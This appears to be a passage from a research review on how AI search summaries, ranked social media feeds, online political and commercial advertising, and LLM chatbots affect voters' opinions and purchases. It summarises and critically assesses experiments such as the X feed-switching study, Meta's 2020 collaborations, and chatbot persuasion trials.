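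The kind of search explains much of the gap. Trending searches are mostly short, and two-word searches returned a summary only 3.4% of the time, compared with 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 84.3% for those starting with "how". If politics follows the same pattern, someone who types a senator's name will seldom see a summary, while someone who asks how a carbon tax works usually will. Weinbrand's results are consistent with this. Searches about political issues returned the fullest summaries, often without prominent links to sources in the text, while Google most often withheld summaries for political figures and sensitive topics.

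Summaries are also more common across all searches than in trending searches. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026), two firms that track search results estimated that 43% and 48% of all Google searches had an AI Overview in July 2026.

Far more voters expect to use Google than a chatbot to research candidates. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters, 62% said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates and 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot. Among voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress, only 9% expected to use a chatbot. Many Google users will read an AI summary even if they did not look for one. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of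 US adults and 72% of those under 30 said they ever read these summaries. In Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), one in ten adults looked at nothing else on the page. None of these polls measured how many people read a summary about a candidate, which Google often does not show, or how many voted differently because of one.

### Quick answers and competing sources

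AI summaries can help people learn. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), readers of AI-written history summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of an expert blog post or Wikipedia. The gain held across levels of income, education and digital literacy. It also held when the summary had a political slant, so a text can teach people facts while swaying their opinions. But the comparison with the blog post favored the AI, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them.

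Google's summaries also draw on fairly good sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored news sites for credibility from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. The summaries' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of results, where half the links went to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. But the first three links, which get most of the clicks, scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources, so someone who would have opened the top result gains little in credibility by reading the summary instead.

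Agarwal and Sen's survey also shows little sign of a benefit to users. People with and without AI Overviews gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Perhaps the summaries save people a few seconds that they don't remember two weeks later.

For practical questions about voting, a link can be more useful than a summary. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI to common questions, such as how to register. The answers had become more accurate but were incomplete and inconsistent, and fewer than half directed people to their state's official election website.

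The summaries draw on at least as wide a range of sites as the ordinary results. The five most cited sites made up 20% of all citations in the summaries, compared with 47% of links on the first page. But the summaries combine their sources into a single text, so readers mostly no longer see the sites compete. A slanted article among ten links affects the people who open it, and the other links may contradict it, whereas a consistent slant in Google's summaries could reach a large part of the more than 2 billion people who, by Google's count, see them.

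If fewer people visit websites, there could eventually be fewer sources to summarise, since many sites depend on visitors for advertising income and subscriptions. At least half of the pages that the summaries cited carried display advertising. Wikipedia carries none, but it recruits its volunteer editors from its readers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite an estimate that AI Overviews have cut traffic to its English articles by about 15%.

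## Do feeds ranked by an algorithm change political views?

Unlike a search page, a social media feed can show political posts to people who were not looking for them. Someone who opens X to read about football may see a post about immigration. Several large experiments have tested whether a feed's ranking changes people's politics.

### From candidate posts to a sorted list

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code. According to the description that X (2026) released with it, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has reacted to before. An AI model then predicts how likely this user is to take each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results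 and sorts the posts by their totals:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action and $w_i$ is its weight. The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, but X chooses the weights, which are negative for actions such as blocking or reporting.

In August 2026, X published the weights it uses to rank posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The formula applies the report weight to the chance that the viewer will report the post, not to the number of reports, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. That chance is usually so small that only a very large weight gives it any influence.

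Suppose an algorithm is choosing which of three posts to put at the top of one user's feed. The user follows all three accounts, and none of them follows back. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.150 | 0.110 |
| Angry post about a senator | 4% | 4% | 0.02% | 0.173 | 0.013 |
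| Local news story | 10% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.075 | 0.055 |

With X's weights, the angry post comes first because the user is four times as likely to reply to it as to the photo. If an engineer cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, the angry post would come last, even though the posts and predictions would be the same and neither weight is based on politics.

X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow. If the angry post came from such an account, its score would fall to 0.130 and the photo would rank first.

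The usual alternative in experiments is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects of taking away people's ranked feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed and followed them for three months.

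The change led people to spend much less time on both platforms and to see more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

The researchers detected no change in participants' political knowledge, in how far apart they were on issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that Meta's other experiments in that election, which cut back reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources and political advertisements, found no effect on polarization either.

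These results are reasonably good evidence that a few months without the algorithm does not reverse any effect it has had on people's political views. They are much weaker evidence that it had no effect, because participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment began.

### Turning it on and off on X

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used these two tabs to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

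Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could compare people who switched with people who didn't, in both directions. Of the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 did not. Of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one.

The table shows the percentage-point differences between those who switched and those who stayed. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

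| Outcome | Effect of switching on | 95% confidence interval | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities match Republicans' (such as immigration and crime) | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

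All the effects of switching the algorithm off were small enough to be due to chance. Party identification and affective polarization did not change in either direction, and those estimates were precise. So the algorithm seems to have changed what people thought about current political questions without changing which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

The 5.5-point rise in the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable amounts to a small group, about 32 of the 580 people who switched the algorithm on, with an interval of about 5 to 59. The 4.7-point rise for priorities is a change in an average score, so it can't be converted into a number of people.

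Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index to guard against chance findings among so many outcomes. The index rose by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21), the strongest single result in the study. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference that large would occur only about 4 times in 1,000. The one-sided AI summaries about topics such as raw milk had an effect about twice as large within minutes, but most people care less about those topics than about Donald Trump.

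The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

The content of the feeds fits the direction of the shift. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts were almost equally common in both. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

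*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a later audit by Morosini, Cen and colleagues, found a similar tilt on X in the weeks after the 2024 election. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts, each controlled by an LLM acting out a persona based on census and survey data. The ranked feed showed more toxic, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed, but no significant increase in left-leaning ones. It showed right-leaning personas fewer left-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. The audit confirms the direction of the tilt but not its effect on people's opinions, because LLMs rather than people were using the accounts.

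### Why switching off may not reverse it

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. For example, someone who switches from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one might see a post by a conservative activist they had never heard of, like it, and follow the account. If they later switch back, the algorithm still affects what they see, because the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, which now include the activist's.

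Several findings support this. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists, while the number of liberal accounts they followed did not change significantly. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts on their chronological tab was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than on the tab of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same accounts as those who kept it on.

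If this is right, the Meta and X results are compatible. The participants on Facebook and Instagram had probably built their lists of friends and pages partly from the algorithm's suggestions, and they kept those lists when the ranking was switched off. An experiment that switches off the algorithm would then miss most of its influence. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation fairly well, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump, but the effect was too small to meet the threshold set before that study.

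The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only 556 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so the 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts represents about ten people. The experiment also never moved people back to the chronological feed after switching them to the ranked one. The claim that their new follows and opinions would last is an inference from a different group, who were already using the ranked feed when the experiment began.

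The two studies' results may also differ because of who had chosen the chronological feed. These people had changed a default setting, and they were slightly older, more often college graduates and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the effect, but they may still have differed in something unmeasured, such as how much they like to control what they read.

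The ranked feed contained less political content than the chronological one on Facebook and Instagram, but more on X. If ranking reduces the amount of politics people see, there is less reason to expect it to change their political views.

Timing may matter too, because many people had made up their minds by the last months of the 2020 campaign, whereas the Trump investigations were still developing in the summer of 2023. The studies also disagree less than they seem to, since neither found an effect on affective polarization. The X study found effects on opinions about specific current events, and such opinions are probably easier to shift.

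### Moving hostile posts up or down

The ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not show which kind of post affects political views. Researchers can test one kind at a time with a browser extension, without the platform's permission. The extension intercepts the feed before it reaches the screen, sends the posts to a server that reorders them, and displays the new order.

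Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested this with 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 election. *Science* published the study in 2025. An LLM checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

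In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra ones that matched the user's own politics. The study lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feed for the first three. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 points warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 points colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness, which users reported inside the feed, also fell in the first group and rose in the second, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but these changes had disappeared by the survey after the study.

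Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The shift was two points on a thermometer, and the comparison makes it sound large mostly because the long-term average moves slowly. It is also a little puzzling that the two experiments had about equally large effects, since the first cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. The intervals are wide, so this could be chance, or the extra posts, which the extension took from other people's feeds, may have been unusually provocative.

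Unlike the X study, this one found an effect on affective polarization, probably because it directly changed how much hostile content people saw. X's own algorithm changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. But Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed, so their result shows that a feed can affect polarization, not that X's feed was already doing so.

### Six months on three platforms

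Stray and colleagues applied the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and extended it from ten days to six months. Their experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. A browser extension changed the feeds of everyone except a control group of 2,729, using one of five rankings for each person. Two rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth added posts that defy stereotypes of either party, and a fifth added news from a politically balanced set of outlets.

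Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. The estimates for the other three rankings were also reductions but were not statistically significant.

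The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news and mental health did not change. If none of the rankings had worked and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result out of ten. The polarization result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so it is supported mainly by the fact that all five rankings shifted polarization in the same direction and that Piccardi and colleagues had already found something similar.

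People with altered feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the extension added news or posts that broke stereotypes.

The experiment is also one of the few tests of whether small effects build up over time, as Cunningham's explanation of small media effects would require. Six months of re-ranking did not produce a bigger shift than ten days had on X. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, since the two studies changed feeds in different ways. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so the ordinary ranking continued on phones, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because users who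 became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking, but nobody has tested this.

The 2023 experiment measured a ranking system that X no longer uses. Elon Musk, who owns X, says the "For You" feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. X has released much of the new system's code and its weights, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* describes. It still keeps private the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Even the complete code and weights would not show how people respond to the feed.

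Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, suggest running experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own ranking and offer it to real users without a company's permission or a browser extension. Researchers would control the algorithm and could switch it on, off and on again. However, Bluesky users may respond differently from Facebook users.

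## Do online advertisements change votes and purchases?

The software that fills a social media feed also decides who sees each advertisement in it. It usually selects people who are likely to click, buy or donate, and many of them would have bought the product or backed the candidate anyway. Simply comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't can therefore make the advertisement look far more effective than it was.

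### Paying for customers who were already coming

eBay discovered the size of this problem by switching its advertisements off. In 2012 it was paying search engines to show an eBay advertisement above the results when people searched for "eBay". The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis describe what happened next in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). When eBay stopped buying these advertisements on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free link to eBay in the ordinary results.

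eBay then stopped its Google advertisements for other searches, such as product names, in a random 30% or so of US regions. Sales there hardly changed. The researchers estimate that eBay was losing about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these advertisements, while a conventional analysis of its data put the return above 1,400%. The advertisements did attract new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have found eBay without them.

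*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) illustrates how comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't can overstate its effect. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show to one person, and each extra sale brings $30 in profit. It breaks even if it persuades 1 in 6,000 viewers to buy. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, the comparison would credit the advertisement with about 600 extra sales per 6,000 viewers instead of one.

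The factor of 600 requires targeted people to be 10 percentage points more likely to buy, which is a large gap. Lewis and Rao describe it as a very modest degree of targeting, a 10% higher chance of buying. If 1% of people would normally buy and 1.1% of the targeted people would, the false effect is only about 6 times the real one. That is still enough to make a campaign that loses money look like an excellent investment.

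### A 35-cent effect

Random assignment removes this bias, but the remaining effect is so small that ordinary variation in what people buy can hide it. Lewis and Rao calculated how large a trial must be, using typical figures from 19 experiments that large US retailers ran with Yahoo. A campaign cost $0.14 per person. If half the price of each sale is profit, the campaign must raise sales by $0.35 per person, or $0.175 in profit, to earn a 25% return. But the average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

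The usual test divides the difference between the two groups by the size of the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}} \times \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in each group, $\Delta$ is the effect per person ($0.35) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation ($75). Lewis and Rao count an effect as detected if $t$ is above 1.65. With 100,000 people in each group, $t$ averages 1.04, and the trial fails to detect this 25% return 74% of the time. With a million in each group, $t$ averages 3.30, and the trial fails to detect it about 5% of the time.

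Even the larger trial shows only that the advertisements had some effect. To tell a 15% return from a −5% return, a retailer would typically need hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data (a person-week is one person observed for one week). *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the study, covers 25 experiments that cost a total of $2.8 million. The median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide, so if the estimated return was 25%, the true return could easily have been −25% or 75%.

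Lewis and Rao did much of this work at Yahoo and later moved to Google and Microsoft, companies with little to gain from the conclusion that advertisers can't tell whether their ads are profitable. They add that the conclusion may not apply to small firms or new products, because an ad can change their sales by a larger proportion.

### Trials on Meta

Advertising platforms now routinely run randomised trials. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes Meta's version, the lift test. Meta's system runs the ad auction as usual for everyone, but if the tested advertisement wins a slot for someone in the control group, the system removes it and shows the runner-up. The difference in purchases between the groups is the effect of the advertisement, but only on the kind of people Meta's algorithm chose to show it to.

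Experiments suggest that advertisements raise purchases, usually by a little. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook experiments with control groups. The median campaign raised purchases and similar final outcomes by about 5%, which is also the rise that Lewis and Rao's typical retailer needed for a 25% return. Gordon and colleagues then tried to estimate the same effects without the control groups, by statistically matching people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. They had thousands of facts about each user, more than an advertiser would normally have. The better of their two methods gave a median of about 24%, nearly five times the experimental figure.

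Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, reports in *The Meta Report* (2025) that, across 640 tests, ads on Meta raised the outcome each brand cared about most by about 19% on average. Haus acknowledges that this figure is not a return on spending. Brands that pay for careful tests also may not be typical.

Many advertisers still rely on last-click attribution, which credits a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked, often within the previous seven days. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, compared this method with the results of 2,226 Meta experiments. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, last-click attribution scored 0.19, while a model that learned from some of the experiments and predicted the results of others scored 0.88. Last-click attribution is much better for deciding whether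 to keep paying for a campaign than for measuring its effect, since it would have led advertisers to a different decision from the experiment in only 12–20% of campaigns. Moakler works at Meta, which benefits if advertisers trust its measurements, though the findings discredit a method that often overstates the effect of advertising.

### Six weeks without political advertisements

Voting is even harder to study than shopping, because the ballot is secret and each person votes once. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of a whole season of online political advertising, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The study was part of the same collaboration between Meta and academics as the experiments that turned off ranked feeds. The academics controlled the text and the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

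The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Meta removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds and filled the gaps with other advertisements. Another group on Facebook lost only list-targeted advertisements, which reach people on a list the advertiser uploads, visitors to its website, or users whom Facebook's algorithm classes as similar to either. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 132 political advertisements over the period.

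Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on any of their nine main outcomes, which included turnout, political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election and opinions of Donald Trump. The estimates for attitudes were precise enough to rule out, for example, effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on polarization and 0.024 on opinions of Trump.

One reason for the lack of effect is that campaigns mostly weren't trying to change minds. Of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw, 46% asked for donations, 26% tried to persuade, 17% collected users' details and 5.5% sold merchandise. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw their own party's advertisements. Independents saw the fewest, and undecided voters saw fewer than decided voters. Much of this targeting was probably deliberate, since a party's supporters are the most likely to give it money.

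The result for votes is much less precise than the article's units suggest. The researchers scored each participant 1 for voting for Trump, −1 for voting for Biden and 0 otherwise, so the average score is Trump's lead as a share of all participants. Their intervals rule out a change of more than 0.027 in this average, which is 2.7 percentage points, but the article mistakenly gives it as 0.027 percentage points. Elsewhere the article correctly converts a change of 0.0049 in the probability of donating to 0.49 percentage points, and its calculation of votes gained per dollar works only if 0.027 means 2.7 points.

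The data are compatible with advertising changing the gap between Biden and Trump by up to 2.7 points. A change that large would require about 1.35 of every 100 people to switch from Biden to Trump. In several states in 2020, the gap was less than one point.

The researchers also estimated a positive effect for the party that paid for the advertisements. People who saw the advertisements gave that party 2.0 more net votes per 100 people than those who did not (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 4.2). The difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the advertisements did nothing.

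The advertisements were also cheap, at about $25 per thousand showings. The data are consistent with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, while an earlier study estimated about 6 for television. They are also consistent with up to $2,208 in extra donations per $1,000, so the advertisements may have made money for campaigns even though they raised the average person's donations by at most $2.50.

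Removing only the list-targeted advertisements was associated with a 2.7-point shift towards Trump, which would suggest that those advertisements had been helping Biden. Allcott and colleagues think the shift was due to chance because they tested many outcomes, removing all political advertisements produced no such shift, and opinions of Trump did not change correspondingly.

The participants had agreed to take part, and the experiment covered only the last weeks of an election in which most people had strong views about both candidates. Advertising may well have a larger effect earlier in a campaign or in races where voters know less about the candidates.

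### What campaigns' own trials found

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, studied 617 advertisements designed to persuade. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested them on more than 500,000 respondents in 146 survey experiments, run in 2018 and 2020 through a company called Swayable. The researchers analysed every experiment, so the campaigns couldn't publish only the successes.

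The table gives the average effect, in percentage points, on how people said they would vote when asked straight after the advertisement. "Downballot" means races for offices below the presidency. The last column assumes that only 14% of the effect would survive outside a survey, which is the median of the guesses Chen and colleagues collected.

| Races | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Average effect if 14% survives |
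|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

The effects were smallest in the race voters knew most about. It was common for an advertisement to be 50% more or less persuasive than average. Hewitt and colleagues tested popular theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive, such as negativity, new facts about the candidate, testimonials and emotional appeals. None of these features predicted persuasiveness well, and some that seemed to work in 2018 failed in 2020. A campaign therefore has to test its advertisements to find the good ones. In the study's simulations, the best strategy was often to spend more than 10% of the media budget on testing. This favours rich campaigns, because they can afford to show a better advertisement to millions of people.

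Critics of field experiments object that researchers usually show people too few advertisements to matter. One pollster compared this to testing the health effects of junk food by feeding people a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by working with Acronym, a left-leaning organisation that spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Trump in five battleground states. Acronym targeted people its models rated as persuadable, but withheld the advertisements from a random group. The 1.7 million people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

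The advertisements had almost no effect on overall turnout, which changed by −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The campaign's effects on turnout were small given that it cost about $5 per person. If the treatment group contained the same mix of people as the whole sample, roughly 1,800 more Biden leaners and 1,300 fewer Trump leaners voted across five states. By comparison, Biden won Wisconsin alone by more than 20,000 votes. Aggarwal and colleagues could see only whether people voted, not whom they voted for, so the experiment would have missed anyone who switched sides.

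### Automatic targeting

The trials above already include one kind of AI, since machine learning chose who saw the advertisements. Better prediction should help advertisers find likely buyers, but an advertisement won't necessarily change what those people do. Haus describes Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising system, as "an amplifier on intent identification", meaning that it is good at finding people who already want something, as eBay's regular customers did.

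A system that looked for people whose behaviour an ad would change might do better. But it would need to learn from experiments, and individual responses are very hard to detect in data as noisy as Lewis and Rao's.

### Advertisements written by LLMs

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by LLMs with ones by human experts. In the first part of the study, 400 people saw advertisements tailored to a personality trait, either openness or neuroticism. They chose the LLM's version over the human one 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie.

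In the second part, 800 people saw advertisements that used a general technique, such as citing an authority or saying that a product is scarce. They preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time, even though those who correctly recognised an advertisement as AI-made were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer it.

Participants chose between two advertisements side by side and did not have to buy anything, so a more attractive advertisement may not sell more. Hewitt and colleagues also found that features professionals value, such as high production quality, did little to predict which political advertisements persuaded people.

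Personalisation seems to add less than its reputation suggests. Some studies reviewed by Meguellati and colleagues found that matching a message to someone's personality makes it more persuasive, while others found little benefit over a strong generic message. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which an LLM argued against the views of nearly 3,700 Americans on immigration or school curriculums. Its arguments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Messages that used the person's demographic details and conversations with the LLM did no better than a single generic paragraph, although other studies have found larger effects from longer political conversations.

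Personalisation is difficult to test on live platforms because the delivery algorithm may show each version of an advertisement to a different audience. The tailored version can then perform better because of who saw it rather than because of the tailoring.

LLMs and image generators make advertisements cheaper to produce. A campaign ad maker said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate (IBTimes UK, *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms*, 2026). A campaign could use the savings to make many more versions of an ad and test them all.

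The spread of effects in Hewitt and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how much testing more advertisements would help. For the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement had an effect of 0.8 points. If effects follow a bell curve and testing always finds the most persuasive advertisement, the best of 10 would have an effect of about 1.3 points and the best of 100 about 1.6. Testing ten times as many advertisements would make the winner only about a quarter more persuasive, and real tests would pick the wrong one fairly often.

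### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Most of this money paid for showing the advertisements rather than making them.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 164 advertisements that used AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Of these, 69% had no disclaimer. The count covers broadcast television and streaming as well as online advertising, and includes advertisements that AI only enhanced, according to the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The group looks for AI disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so it inevitably misses some. Total political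 advertising spending had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to its *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so AI advertisements were probably less than 3% of spending at that point.

Most of the money supported Republicans. Deck reports that Republicans had 90% of the advertisements, while NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that they had more than 90% of the spending. NHPR's version fits the earlier counts better, since in September Republicans had 80% of the advertisements and 83% of the spending.

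Many of the candidates promoted by these AI advertisements lost, and several strategists told NPR that the advertisements had not been pivotal. This is weak evidence about their effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done with ordinary advertisements, and 2026 may have been a bad year for Republicans. In Texas, Ken Paxton's side used AI advertisements in both the Republican Senate primary, which he won, and the general election, which he lost.

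Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects campaigns to use data from 2026 to target individuals with AI-generated advertisements based on their online behaviour. He thinks such advertisements will become more effective, but Argyle's results suggest that writing a different message for each voter may help a campaign very little.

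## Is a chatbot better at persuading voters than an advertisement?

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In studies that pay people to take part, recent chatbots change more opinions than real campaign advertisements. Outside these studies, a campaign first has to get voters to start the conversation, which costs much more than showing them a video.

### Conversations before three elections

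*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to an LLM before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The LLM received these answers, along with a randomly chosen instruction to argue for Harris or for Trump. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again.

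Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The table shows the difference between the two groups' final ratings on the 100-point scale, adjusted for their earlier ratings. In some Canadian and Polish conversations, the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence.

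| Vote | People in the experiment | Gap between the groups (points) | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Psychedelics measure (people without strong views) | 193 | 22.7 | not tested |

The gap includes movement in both directions, so if the two American chatbots were equally effective, each moved the average person it talked to by only about 1.4 points. They had more effect on voters who opposed their candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

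That comparison probably overstates the chatbot's advantage, since it uses the people whose views had the most room to change and takes the advertising figure from other studies. Vote intentions allow a fairer comparison. After the conversation, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. Hewitt and colleagues found an average effect of 0.8 points for advertisements in the 2020 presidential race. The chatbots were perhaps twice as persuasive as an advertisement, though their figures compare answers before and after the conversation, because the American experiment had no neutral chatbot. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

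The chatbots, like advertisements, had the most influence where voters had the least settled opinions.

Lin and colleagues questioned the participants again more than a month after the American experiment. About 34% of the average person's immediate change in preference remained, or 25% if everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view. These estimates are based on a correlation between each person's early and later changes. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups gave a similar figure, 26%, but the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

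### What makes a chatbot persuasive

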